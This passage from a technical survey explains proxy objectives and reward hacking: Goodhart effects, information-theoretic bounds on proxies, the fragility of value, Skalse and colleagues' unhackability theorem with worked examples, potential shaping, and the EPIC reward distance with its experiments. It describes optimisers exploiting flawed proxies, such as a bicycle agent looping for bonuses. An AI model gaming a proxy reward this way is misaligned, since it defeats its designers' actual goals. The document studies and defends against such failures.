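Armstrong also suggests more natural cases. Someone who cares about average welfare might use the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy, or the proxy might be a function of the goal with diminishing returns, such as its logarithm. One commenter objects that, without uncertainty, maximising the logarithm of a goal V leads to the same actions as maximising V. The commenter also gives the example of a goal V = X² + Y with a proxy U = X, where ignoring Y matters relatively less as X grows.

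Most of the replies argue that V′ is an unfair example because its definition includes U. One compares it to drawing the bullseye after taking the shot. Armstrong answers that the relation is symmetric, since V = 2U − V′, and that V and V′ are almost equally hard to define. Another commenter disagrees because, if U is GDP and V is human flourishing, V′ is "twice GDP minus human flourishing", which is clearly more complicated than V.

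A more developed reply starts from the idea that two quantities are normally unrelated unless there is a reason for them to be related. A correlation in familiar circumstances is not enough reason to expect one elsewhere. GDP and flourishing are linked only by a correlation of this kind, so strong optimisation of GDP should break it, and flourishing should fall back to its average. Physical law relates an object's mass to its number of protons and neutrons, so that correlation survives much stronger optimisation. V′ and U also have a reason to be related, because they are related by definition.

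This reply explains why the proxy stops helping, but returning to the average lowers V only if V started above it. Armstrong is therefore still right that something about the goal has to explain the fall. The missing-attributes model provides one explanation. It assumes that more of every attribute is better, whereas V′ in the budget example improves as b disappears. Few human goals are like V′. In *All I know is Goodhart*, the proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal a factory makes and the goal is the number of nails. Nobody wants the reversed goal, which would be twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails.

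The same post proposes using this knowledge as a safeguard. An agent that knows only the proxy, and considers errors in opposite directions equally likely, will maximise the proxy because the errors cancel out. If the agent also knows that maximising the proxy is worse than some default behaviour, the errors no longer cancel, and it will act differently. One commenter objects that the agent may just find another policy with a very high proxy score, and that this knowledge reveals little about that policy. A reply to the comment agrees that a single bit of information is of limited use.

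### Closeness measured in bits

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure closeness by the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, the average number of bits that the proxy reveals about the true reward. If the agent builds its proxy from a *k*-bit message sent by the designer, the mutual information is at most *k*. A choice between two given answers carries at most one bit, so a data set of 300,000 comparisons carries at most 300,000 bits.

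This measure describes a procedure for producing proxies, averaged over the goals that the designer might have, rather than the distance between two particular metrics. It can show that a proxy contains too little information to be safe, but a high value does not guarantee a good result. For example, a proxy equal to the true reward multiplied by −1 contains all the information in the true reward, but maximising it gives the worst outcome.

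Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two values. The "contemporary value" is the best average result from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably just fall over. The "primordial value" is the best average result from a highly capable agent that maximises a reward function containing no such information. This agent might rearrange the world arbitrarily. The paper assumes that this is much worse than falling over, and it calls performance catastrophic if it is below a threshold *t* between the two values.

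The theorem is a lower bound on the information needed to stay at or above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ D/*p*

Here *p* measures how reliably the agent can bring about one specific outcome. For each outcome, we take the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could produce it, and average this over possible environments. The largest of these averages is *p*. The other term, D, compares the threshold with *q*, which is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward in that case:

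D = *t* log₂(*t*/*q*) + (1 − *t*) log₂((1 − *t*)/(1 − *q*))

If *t* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits.

A simplified case in the paper explains the division by *p*. The outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, and the agent can reach only the outcomes in one group. The designer does not know which one, so the proxy has to put a safe outcome at the top of almost every group. The proxy needs about D bits for each group, and information about one group does not help with another.

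Besides the gap between the two values, the theorem relies on these assumptions:

- The reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.
- The designer fixes the proxy in advance, and the agent then learns the environment and maximises the proxy fully.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution.
- The true rewards are independent of what the agent can achieve in its environment.

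The least realistic assumption is that the draws are independent, so the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, however similar. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version for groups of similar outcomes, where rewards are equal within a group and independent between groups. In this version, *p* is the highest probability of reaching any one group. They argue that *p* would still be tiny, assuming that similar outcomes are either all reachable or all unreachable.

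That argument fails if even one group, such as "the agent switches itself off and life goes on", is broad enough to be reachable almost everywhere. Then *p* is close to 1 and the bound drops to about 4 bits. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against proxies that score outcomes one by one, but a much weaker one against proxies that capture a few broad, reliable distinctions. Reward models built on language models may also inherit much information about human preferences from ordinary text, beyond what the comparisons provide.

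A further result, called "Goldilocks' Law" in the paper, concerns weaker optimisation. The optimiser starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best before anyone knows the environment or the true reward. It then maximises the proxy with a KL penalty for moving away from this starting mixture. If some of these policies may turn out to be better than others, then for any positive limit on the number of bits, there is a proxy within that limit and a level of optimisation pressure that together beat the contemporary value on average.

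As with best-of-two sampling, the gain depends on the covariance between proxy and goal across the starting policies. Under very light optimisation pressure, the change in true value is roughly the pressure multiplied by this covariance, so even a weak positive relationship is enough to produce a gain. The theorem shows only that a proxy too poor for a very capable agent may still be useful to a weaker one. It does not give the size of the gain or the right amount of pressure.

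### Limiting optimisation without knowing the breaking point

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues less formally for a similar conclusion about general-purpose AI. Nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can work out how the proxy's errors behave at the extremes or where further optimisation starts to do harm. Since the errors can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy doesn't constrain, the paper considers it plausible that continued optimisation will, by default, eventually reduce how well the true goal is met, and it calls for a limit on optimisation.

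The budget example supports the claim about the breaking point, because someone who sees only a will notice nothing special at a = 5. But the same ignorance makes it hard to decide where the limit should be. It also weakens the claim about the default, because we cannot know that the errors are the harmful kind if we cannot know how they behave. The missing-attributes model makes the claim about the default more credible where attributes compete for resources and the proxy ignores some that people could not do without.

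The paper adds that a trained model will not fully maximise even a perfect objective, because its size, its data and its training are all limited. These limits have different effects. Finite data changes the proxy itself and can add new errors. A smaller model or a shorter training run mainly reduces optimisation pressure, which may help if the proxy is poor. The paper's own suggestions, stopping early and restricting a model's capacity, deliberately increase two of the three shortfalls that it identifies. (Stopping rules that use the angle between goal and proxy try to replace this general caution with a calculation.)

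### The fragility of value

The strongest claim about incomplete proxies is the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's, that almost any error in a goal would make its optimum worthless. He argues that human value has several dimensions, and that losing just one could make the future worthless. For example, people might replay a single perfect experience forever if they couldn't get bored, or live in machines that simulate happiness if they didn't care about reality. Joe Carlsmith examines this idea in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*.

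Whether losing one dimension is that bad depends on how the attributes combine. In the budget example, V falls without limit as b approaches zero, however large a is. If the goal were √a + √b instead, with the same proxy and missing attribute, the best division would score 4.47 and spending everything on a would score 3.16, a loss of 29%. Value is more fragile when its parts are useless without each other than when one part can substitute for another.

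Carlsmith cites the researcher Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples are very specific kinds of "slightly different". Removing boredom deletes a whole dimension, which is a larger change than giving it slightly too much or too little weight. Yudkowsky sometimes seems to make the broader claim too. He suggests that if one began to mutate a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness, the value of the result would fall off rapidly. The budget example is compatible with either view. Doubling the weight on ln a lowers the value of the result by only 0.12, while replacing the logarithms with 1.01a + b is ruinous.

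The closest Carlsmith finds to a formal argument is extremal Goodhart, applied to two slightly different goals. On this argument, once optimisation reaches states where the two goals no longer agree, the best state for one is no better than a random state for the other, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little. Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, because it needs an account of when and why the goals stop agreeing. Two goals can also have different optima without large regret, since the best state for one may still score well on the other.

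Carlsmith also applies the argument to people. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree on most everyday questions with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But at the extreme, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. If every small difference in values mattered this much, most people's ideal futures would be worthless to most other people. One could avoid this conclusion by assuming that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a strong, convenient and so far undefended hypothesis.

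Carlsmith nevertheless expects that many people's ideal futures would be far better than worthless by other people's standards. If so, some differences in values are tolerable even under strong optimisation, and knowing which ones could help in judging AI systems. Some human desires may saturate, so that once people have enough for themselves and their families, other values guide their choices. Carlsmith asks whether an AI's values could saturate too. In the budget example, if the proxy stops rising at a = 5, the optimiser gains nothing by taking more from b after that point.

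## Requiring that a better proxy score never means a worse outcome

In the budget example, even the proxy that stops rising at a = 5 can score a worse state above a better one. It gives 5 to the state with a = 9.99, where V is −2.30, and only 1 to the state with a = 1, where V is 2.20. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, propose a standard that excludes every case like this. They call two reward functions U and V "hackable" if there are policies π and π′ such that:

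J_U(π′) > J_U(π) and J_V(π′) < J_V(π)

Here J_U and J_V are a policy's values under the proxy and the true reward. The two reward functions are "unhackable" if switching from one policy to another never raises J_U while lowering J_V. This standard covers every pair of policies, however different, because reinforcement learning is unpredictable. A program may stay on a mediocre policy for a long time and then suddenly find one with a much higher score.

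Ties do not count against a proxy, so a constant proxy, which gives every policy the same score, always passes. A proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the goal does also passes. This leaves open whether any other proxy can pass.

### Why almost no proxy passes

Proxies in between are easy to find if we compare only single, certain outcomes. Suppose three states have true value V of 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 to the best state and 0 to the others. Moving to a state with a higher proxy score never lowers V. But swapping the middle state for a gamble with a 10% chance of the best state and a 90% chance of the worst raises the expected proxy score from 0 to 0.1 and lowers expected V from 1 to 0.2. Policies can create such gambles by acting at random.

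Skalse and colleagues prove that if two reward functions are unhackable on the set of all policies, including random ones, then they rank all policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem holds in any environment with finitely many states and actions.

The standard therefore leaves very little freedom in designing a proxy. Skalse and colleagues note in *STARC* that only three kinds of change to a reward function preserve the ranking of all policies: positive rescaling, potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible next states without changing the average for any state and action. A useful proxy that meets the standard must contain everything in the goal that affects a choice between policies.

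### The proof in two dimensions

The example of the person who is either rested or tired is small enough to draw. Let *x* be the discounted frequency of walking when rested and *y* that of walking when tired. These two numbers determine the other two frequencies in the occupancy measure. Karwowski and colleagues show that, in general, the occupancy measures fill a flat-sided shape with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions.

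Here the shape is a triangle. Its corners are the policies that never act at random: always staying in, always walking, and walking only when rested. (Someone who would walk only when tired never gets tired, so this policy coincides with staying in.)

The true value is 3*x* − *y*, or (3, −1) as a vector. A proxy that gives 1 for walking when rested and 0 for walking when tired has the value *x*, so its vector is (1, 0).

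| Policy | *x* | *y* | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stays in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walks half the time when rested, never when tired | 0.8 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Always walks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Walks only when rested | 1.33 | 0 | 4 | 1.33 |

The proxy is hackable even though it ranks the three corners correctly and its best policy is also the best for the goal. Switching from the second policy in the table to always walking raises the proxy from 0.8 to 1 but lowers the true value from 2.4 to 2.

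The general proof finds such a switch by solving two equations. We want a step (Δ*x*, Δ*y*) that raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true value by 1:

Δ*x* = 1

3Δ*x* − Δ*y* = −1

The solution is (1, 4). This step is too long for the triangle, but we can shrink it. Someone who tosses a coin every day to decide whether to walk is at the point (0.75, 0.25), inside the triangle. Taking a twentieth of the step from there leads to (0.80, 0.45), which is still inside. The proxy rises from 0.75 to 0.80 and the true value falls from 2.00 to 1.95. Under the new policy, the person walks 58% of the time when rested and 72% when tired.

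This works for any two vectors that do not lie along the same line, because the two equations then always have a solution. Since values are linear in the occupancy measure, a step has the same effect wherever it starts, and a short enough step from an interior point stays inside the shape. If the vectors point in opposite directions, every step that raises one value lowers the other. In the remaining cases, either one vector is a positive multiple of the other, so the rankings are identical, or one reward is constant.

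The argument works even for a small region of policies, so most ways of restricting the policies don't help. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if we allow only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that rarely act at random. Skalse's later summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, adds policies close to a given base policy. Keeping a language model near its base model may limit the damage from a bad proxy but cannot make the proxy unhackable.

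### Finite sets of policies and simplification

With finitely many policies, the small step may not be possible. If only the three corners of the triangle are available, the proxy (1, 0) passes. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies and any goal, some proxy passes without being constant or ranking the policies exactly as the goal does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward function can only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order, or as all equal.

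Gradually turning the goal's vector towards its opposite, and stopping when two policies first tie, gives such a proxy. Turning it all the way would reverse the order of every pair of policies, but a pair must tie before its order reverses, so the proxy at the first tie has lost a distinction without reversing one. In the triangle, turning (3, −1) one way gives the first tie at (3, 1), which scores always walking and walking only when rested at 4 each. Turning it the other way gives the first tie at (1, −1), which scores staying in and always walking at 0 each.

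Skalse and colleagues call a proxy like this a "simplification" of the goal. It turns at least one difference in value into a tie, keeps all existing ties and reverses no rankings. Their main example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms and earns a separate reward for each.

| True reward for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Unhackable |
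| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Hackable: the proxy prefers the attic to the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Hackable: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen |

The proxy in the third row is a simplification, but the one in the first row is not, because it breaks the tie between cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen. A proxy can safely leave things out here as long as, in total, they matter no more than any single thing it keeps.

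Even the safe cases are safe only if the robot never acts at random. In the first row, suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. Its proxy value is 0.9 and its true value is 1.9. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, the proxy value rises to 1 and the true value falls to 1.

Some goals have no simplification except a constant. Skalse and colleagues study a two-state problem that amounts to the walking example with an even chance of starting rested or tired. All four non-random policies now behave differently. Under the true reward used above, walking only when tired is worth −1, always staying in and always walking are worth 0, and walking only when rested is worth 3. A simplification would have to keep the two policies worth 0 tied and make a third tie with them. But three points that are not on one line determine a flat surface, so if three of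 these policies tie, the fourth does too.

Even where a suitable proxy exists, constructing it this way requires knowing the true goal, which the designer doesn't. Skalse also writes in the summary that the finite result is unlikely to help much in practice, because the proxy is essentially a slightly altered copy of the goal. The number of non-random policies grows quickly (ten states with two actions each allow 1,024), and the more policies there are, the less we can usually turn the vector before two of them tie.

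### Unhackability compared with regret

The next table applies the standard to six proxies for the walking example, where the true value ranges from 0 to 4. Each proxy assigns a score of 0 to staying in.

| Proxy reward for walking when rested, when tired | Three corners only | All policies | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −1 (the goal itself) | Unhackable | Unhackable | 0 |
| 1, 0 | Unhackable | Hackable | 0 |
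| 3, 1 | Unhackable | Hackable | 0 to 2 |
| 1, 1 | Hackable | Hackable | 2 |
| −3, 1 (the goal reversed) | Hackable | Hackable | 4 |
| 0, 0 | Unhackable | Unhackable | 0 to 4 |

When all policies are available, the standard rates a proxy with no regret the same as the goal reversed, so we cannot use it to choose between two imperfect proxies. A proxy can also pass and still have high regret, because the standard counts ties as harmless. On the three corners, the proxy (3, 1) passes, but an optimiser that breaks its tie the wrong way always walks and loses half the attainable value.

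The standard also ignores the size of a loss. A proxy reward of 3 and −0.99 is hackable, although no switch that raises it can lower the true value by more than 0.01. (The STARC distances, covered below, do grade proxies and put limits on regret.)

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies with a low proxy value and a high true value as evidence against a proxy even when optimisation is unlikely to find them. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the standard "clearly too restrictive" and base their own definition on correlation instead.

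Hackable proxies don't always cause a visible failure. Karwowski and colleagues optimised randomly generated proxies in many small environments. By the theorem, nearly all of these proxies must have been hackable, but the true value rose and then fell in only 19.3% of the experiments.

This limits what we can conclude about AI systems from the theorem. Skalse and colleagues infer that a reward function for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to people's broader values, so designers should restrict the available policies, limit optimisation or avoid relying on reward functions. The inference is valid, but the theorem does not show that the resulting harm would be large or likely.

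### Relaxed versions

Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring disagreements where the true values differ by at most ε, or weighting disagreements by how likely optimisation is to encounter them. They leave both ideas for future work.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* relaxes the requirement in a related way for agents that plan using an inaccurate model of their environment. Each policy has one value in the real environment and another in the model. The paper proves that the original theorem still holds in this setting, so unless the two sets of values rank all policies identically or one set is constant, some switch between policies raises the value in the model and lowers it in the real environment. It then counts a disagreement only if both values change by more than ε, in opposite directions. Such a disagreement is impossible if the two values of every policy are within ε of each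 other, because the two changes can then differ by at most 2ε, and a disagreement requires them to differ by more.

For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, and the model misplaces at most one percentage point of probability at any step. Values then lie between 0 and 10. If the true and modelled values rank two options in opposite orders, the gap between the options is at most 0.83 under at least one of the two.

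The same reasoning applies to two reward functions. If they never differ by more than *c* on a single step, then ε can be *c*/(1 − γ). But requiring a large change in both values can hide serious losses when the set of policies is small. On the three corners, a proxy reward of 3 and 1.01 scores always walking 0.01 higher than walking only when rested, but choosing always walking loses 2 in true value. With ε at 0.1, this relaxation would not count that loss. The version that Skalse and colleagues suggest is better for judging proxies, because it depends only on the change in true value and so would count the loss.

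In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the strict definition but apply it to only two policies. Their method optimises the proxy, collects preferences between runs of the resulting policy and runs of a reference policy, and corrects the proxy where it conflicts with those preferences. They prove that once a correction leaves the proxy's best policy unchanged, the repaired proxy is unhackable on the set containing that policy and the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free preferences over every pair of runs.

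This guarantee means that the new policy is at least as good as the reference, but it doesn't cover any other policy. In experiments with simulated preferences, the method beat the reference policy on all four tasks. On one of them, controlling blood glucose in diabetes patients, longer training on the repaired proxy eventually made the results worse.

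## EPIC: comparing reward functions without training a policy

Almost every useful proxy is hackable, as the worst ones are, but a distance can still distinguish better proxies from worse ones. Before 2020, researchers usually judged a learned reward function by training a policy on it and watching how the policy behaved, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method. This method gives a false negative when training fails to optimise a good reward function, and a false positive when a bad one happens to produce the right behaviour, as in the earlier example of states A, B and C.

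Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing reward functions directly, using a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). The main obstacle is that two reward functions can assign very different numbers and still express the same preferences.

### Potential shaping

Designers often add rewards to help a program learn faster, such as a bonus for progress towards a goal. This can go wrong. A program learning to ride a bicycle received such a bonus and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus on every lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of added rewards to bonuses that lack a particular form, now called potential shaping. It gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and rewards each step for the change in potential:

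R′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

To see why this is harmless, add up the extra rewards over a run that visits *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, discounting each step as usual:

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(*s*₁) and the second subtracts it. Later potentials cancel in the same way, so after T steps only γ^T Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀) remains. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. This leaves −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on the starting state, so the policy cannot change it.

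In the walking example, γ is ½ and the true reward is 3 for walking when rested, −1 for walking when tired and 0 for staying in. Suppose being tired has a potential of 2 and being rested has a potential of 0. The shaped reward is then 4 for walking when rested, 0 for staying in when rested, and −2 for either choice when tired. For someone who starts rested, always walking is still worth 4 − 2 = 2, and walking only when rested is still worth 4/3 × 4 − 2/3 × 2 = 4. These values don't change because shaping adds 1 to the reward on each day that ends with the person tired and subtracts 2 the next day, which is worth 1 after discounting.

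Adding a constant *c* to every reward is also potential shaping, with a potential of *c*/(γ − 1) in every state. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. If any other term is added, the best policy under the new reward can be worse under the original reward in some environment. Gleave and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number.

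### The three steps

EPIC first converts each reward function to a standard form that is the same for all its shaped versions. This requires weights over states and weights over actions. Let M(*s*) be the average reward for leaving state *s* when we draw both the action and the next state at random from these weights, and let M̄ be the average of M over all states. The standard, or canonical, form is:

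C(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γM(*s*′) − M(*s*) − γM̄

This is itself a form of potential shaping, with M as the potential. If someone has already shaped R with a potential Φ, then M(*s*) contains −Φ(*s*) plus a constant. The term γM(*s*′) cancels the added γΦ(*s*′), the term −M(*s*) cancels the added −Φ(*s*), and the constants also cancel.

The second step is to calculate the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical forms. This takes another set of weights, the coverage distribution, which says how much each transition from one state to the next counts. The third step converts the correlation to a distance:

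D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. It is a pseudometric.

In the walking example, let both states and both actions be equally likely. Under the true reward, M is 1.5 for rested and −0.5 for tired, and M̄ is 0.5. The canonical reward for walking when rested is 3 − 0.25 − 1.5 − 0.25 = 1. The next table shows all four possible transitions and includes the proxy that gives a reward of 1 for every walk.

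| Transition | True reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both | Proxy | Canonical form of proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, walks, is then tired | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rested, stays in, is then rested | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Tired, walks, is then tired | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tired, stays in, is then rested | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The canonical form favours walking when rested and staying in when tired, which is the best policy. If the four transitions have equal weight, the products of the last column with the canonical true reward are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. They sum to zero, so the correlation is zero and the distance is 0.71.

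| Reward function | EPIC distance from the true reward | Distance without the canonical step | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward after shaping | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 for walking when rested, otherwise 0 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 1 for every walk | 0.71 | 0.58 | 2 |
| True reward multiplied by −1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Without the canonical step, the true reward's own shaped version looks slightly further away than a proxy that really differs from it.

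That proxy, in the second row, has a positive EPIC distance even though its regret is zero. It could do harm in an environment where staying in didn't cure tiredness. The person would be permanently tired after the first walk, and staying in would earn more true reward from then on. The proxy would score both choices equally, so an optimiser that broke the tie by choosing to walk would lose 1.

### The regret bound

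Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret. If D is the distance between the true reward R and the proxy, then for finitely many states and actions:

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × D/(1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the weighted root mean square of the true reward, a measure of its typical size. K is large enough that, for every transition, K times its weight in the coverage distribution is at least the probability that the best policy for either reward function makes that transition at any given time. If one of these policies spends half its time on a transition with a weight of 0.001, K must be at least 500.

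K corresponds to 1/*w* in the earlier bound for single states, where *w* was the smaller of two weights. The average gap between the rewards along a policy's path is at most K times the average gap under the coverage distribution. The rest of the proof converts average gaps to root-mean-square gaps, which the Pearson distance measures, and then undoes the rescaling.

With uniform weights on all transitions, K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions. That is 8 in the walking example, counting impossible transitions such as walking and being rested afterwards. The proxy that rewards every walk is at a distance of 0.54 from the true reward, which gives a bound of about 220. The actual regret is 2, and no policy can lose more than 4. The bound falls below 4 only when the distance is below 0.01, which requires a correlation above 0.9998. The bound is therefore mainly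 useful for showing that regret goes to zero as the distance does.

Leaving out impossible transitions makes K smaller. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a 10 × 10 grid where an agent can move one cell in four directions. Fewer than 400 transitions are possible, but uniform weights on every combination of state, action and next state would allow K to reach 40,000. However, if impossible transitions are left out, the coverage distribution no longer matches the independent draws in the canonical step, and Skalse and colleagues point out that such a mismatch breaks some of EPIC's theoretical results.

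The guarantee holds in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, as long as K covers the policies that are optimal there. But it applies only to optimal policies, not to the partly trained ones that developers often use. It also bounds regret only in absolute units. EPIC is not sound when regret is measured as a share of the goal's range (the proof is in the STARC section below).

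With a continuum of states, an optimal policy may follow a path that has zero weight, and then no finite K exists. Gleave and colleagues handle this case by assuming smooth rewards. Their bound then includes an extra term for how far the weights would have to move to match the policy's path.

### Experiments with written and learned rewards

The first experiments, from 2020, used small tasks where the right answer was known. In a grid of nine cells, EPIC gave a distance of 0 between one reward function and a rescaled and shaped version of it. It gave a distance of 0.27 between two others, Path and Cliff. These have the same best policy if every move succeeds, so the rollout method could rate them as equivalent, but their best policies differ if the agent sometimes slips. The best policy for Cliff then follows the top row, with a penalty of 1, because the direct route risks a fall with a penalty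 of 4.

Gleave and colleagues also built two simpler distances for comparison:

- Episode return correlation (ERC) is the Pearson distance between the total returns of whole runs. Shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from each return, so if runs start in different places, equivalent reward functions can look far apart.
- Nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC) searches through all the reward functions equivalent to one of the pair for the one closest to the other. The search is slow and often stops short of the true minimum, and the result can depend on the direction of comparison.

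In a task where a point moves along a line towards a target, the distance between two equivalent reward functions was less than 0.001 with EPIC, 0.58 with NPEC and 0.56 with ERC. A quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while NPEC took over eight hours and training policies would have taken about four hours. ERC had one advantage in a task with a hopping robot, where it rated rewards for running and backflipping as more similar when both were for the same direction. EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 for all such pairs.

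The main test was PointMaze, where a point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. The researchers used four methods to learn reward functions from artificial data based on the true reward. One method fitted the true rewards directly and another used preferences between short runs. The other two inferred a reward from expert demonstrations by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), one using states alone and the other using states and actions. The coverage distribution came from a policy acting at random, an expert policy or a mixture that kept switching between them. The researchers then trained policies on each reward function and measured their true returns, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. In the table, distances are multiplied by 1,000. The true reward's distance from itself is not exactly zero because it is estimated from samples.

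| Reward function | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to true rewards | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
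| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC ranked the four learned rewards in the same order under all three distributions, and the two with small distances gave good policies in both mazes. The baselines depended much more on coverage. Under random behaviour, NPEC put the states-only AIRL reward 96 times as far from the true reward as the reward learned from preferences, but under expert behaviour it was twice as far. For ERC, the corresponding ratio fell from 22 to about 1.5.

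The AIRL results also include a false positive of the kind that motivated EPIC. AIRL trains a policy alongside the reward function, and these policies did well in the original maze (returns of −5.43 and −5.05). Someone judging the reward functions by these policies would have approved them, but new policies trained from scratch on the same rewards failed.

### Mirage

The last row of the table, Mirage, is a reward function that Gleave and colleagues designed to make all three distances fail. It equals the true reward except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than at the goal. This state is far from the start and on the opposite side of the wall, so a random policy rarely reaches it, and an expert heading for the goal is even less likely to.

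Under random behaviour, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward is 17.0 (multiplied by 1,000), smaller than that of any learned reward. The estimate is unstable, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.49 to 35.2, as expected when it depends on a few chance visits to the mirage. Under expert behaviour the distance is 0.05, the same as the true reward's distance from itself. Yet policies trained on Mirage got an average true return of −30.4, about as bad as those trained on the worst learned reward. ERC and NPEC did no better; ERC, for example, gave Mirage a distance of less than 0.01 under expert behaviour.

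Under the mixture, the distance rises to 397. The expert half often takes the point round the wall, and the random half makes it stray from the route to the goal, so the mixture reaches the mirage much more often. Gleave and colleagues conclude that the coverage distribution should be broad but plausible. An expert's path covers too few transitions, while drawing states independently puts weight on jumps that can't happen.

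They also tested four deliberately bad distributions. With one that confined a random policy to a tiny square away from the goal, the reward fitted to the true rewards had a distance of 705, worse than the second AIRL reward's 558. Under all four, Mirage had a smaller distance to the true reward than any learned reward did.

Mirage is consistent with the regret bound, because K is very large when the coverage distribution almost never includes the transitions that an optimal policy makes. But K depends on the optimal policies, which are usually unknown, so the user can't tell from the calculation that K is large. The mixture worked because it happened to reach this mirage, and it would miss one in a corner that neither policy visits. Mirage is an example of the general problem with low-weight states, in a maze small enough to check.

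Gleave and colleagues note that any method of testing a reward function from outside, including the rollout method, can only predict what happens on transitions that the test visits. But the rollout method would have caught the error in this case, because training searches for high proxy scores and so found the mirage that random sampling had mostly missed. Direct comparison and a trial run therefore miss partly different errors, and Gleave and colleagues recommend reporting EPIC alongside results from trained policies.

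### Ignoring the environment's dynamics

EPIC does not use the probabilities with which actions lead to new states, so the distances it measures can remain useful when the environment changes. Policies trained in the first maze run into the wall in the second, but the distances measured in the first maze still separate the good reward functions from the bad.

The drawback is that the canonical step averages over transitions that can never happen. Suppose a proxy equals the true reward in the walking example, except that it gives −5 instead of 3 for walking and being rested afterwards. This transition never happens, so the proxy is perfect in practice. But the −5 lowers M for the rested state from 1.5 to −0.5, and the distance becomes 0.41 even if the coverage distribution includes only possible transitions. EPIC therefore gives this proxy a larger distance from the true reward than it gives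 the one that ignores walking when tired.

Learned reward functions are especially prone to this because their training data contains no impossible transitions, so their output on those transitions is arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) tested this in two simulated tasks. In one, an agent steers between bouncing balls, and a reward model fitted to a shaped version of the true reward produced policies at least as good as those trained on the true reward. EPIC still gave the model a distance of 0.69 under random behaviour, close to the value for unrelated rewards. Retraining the model on randomly paired states, which include impossible transitions, reduced the distance to 0.014.

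In the other task, a robot arm reaches for a target. The EPIC distance to the true reward was slightly smaller for a reward learned from preferences (0.165) than for a fitted one (0.182), but the reward learned from preferences led to a lower return (32.8 against 82.3).

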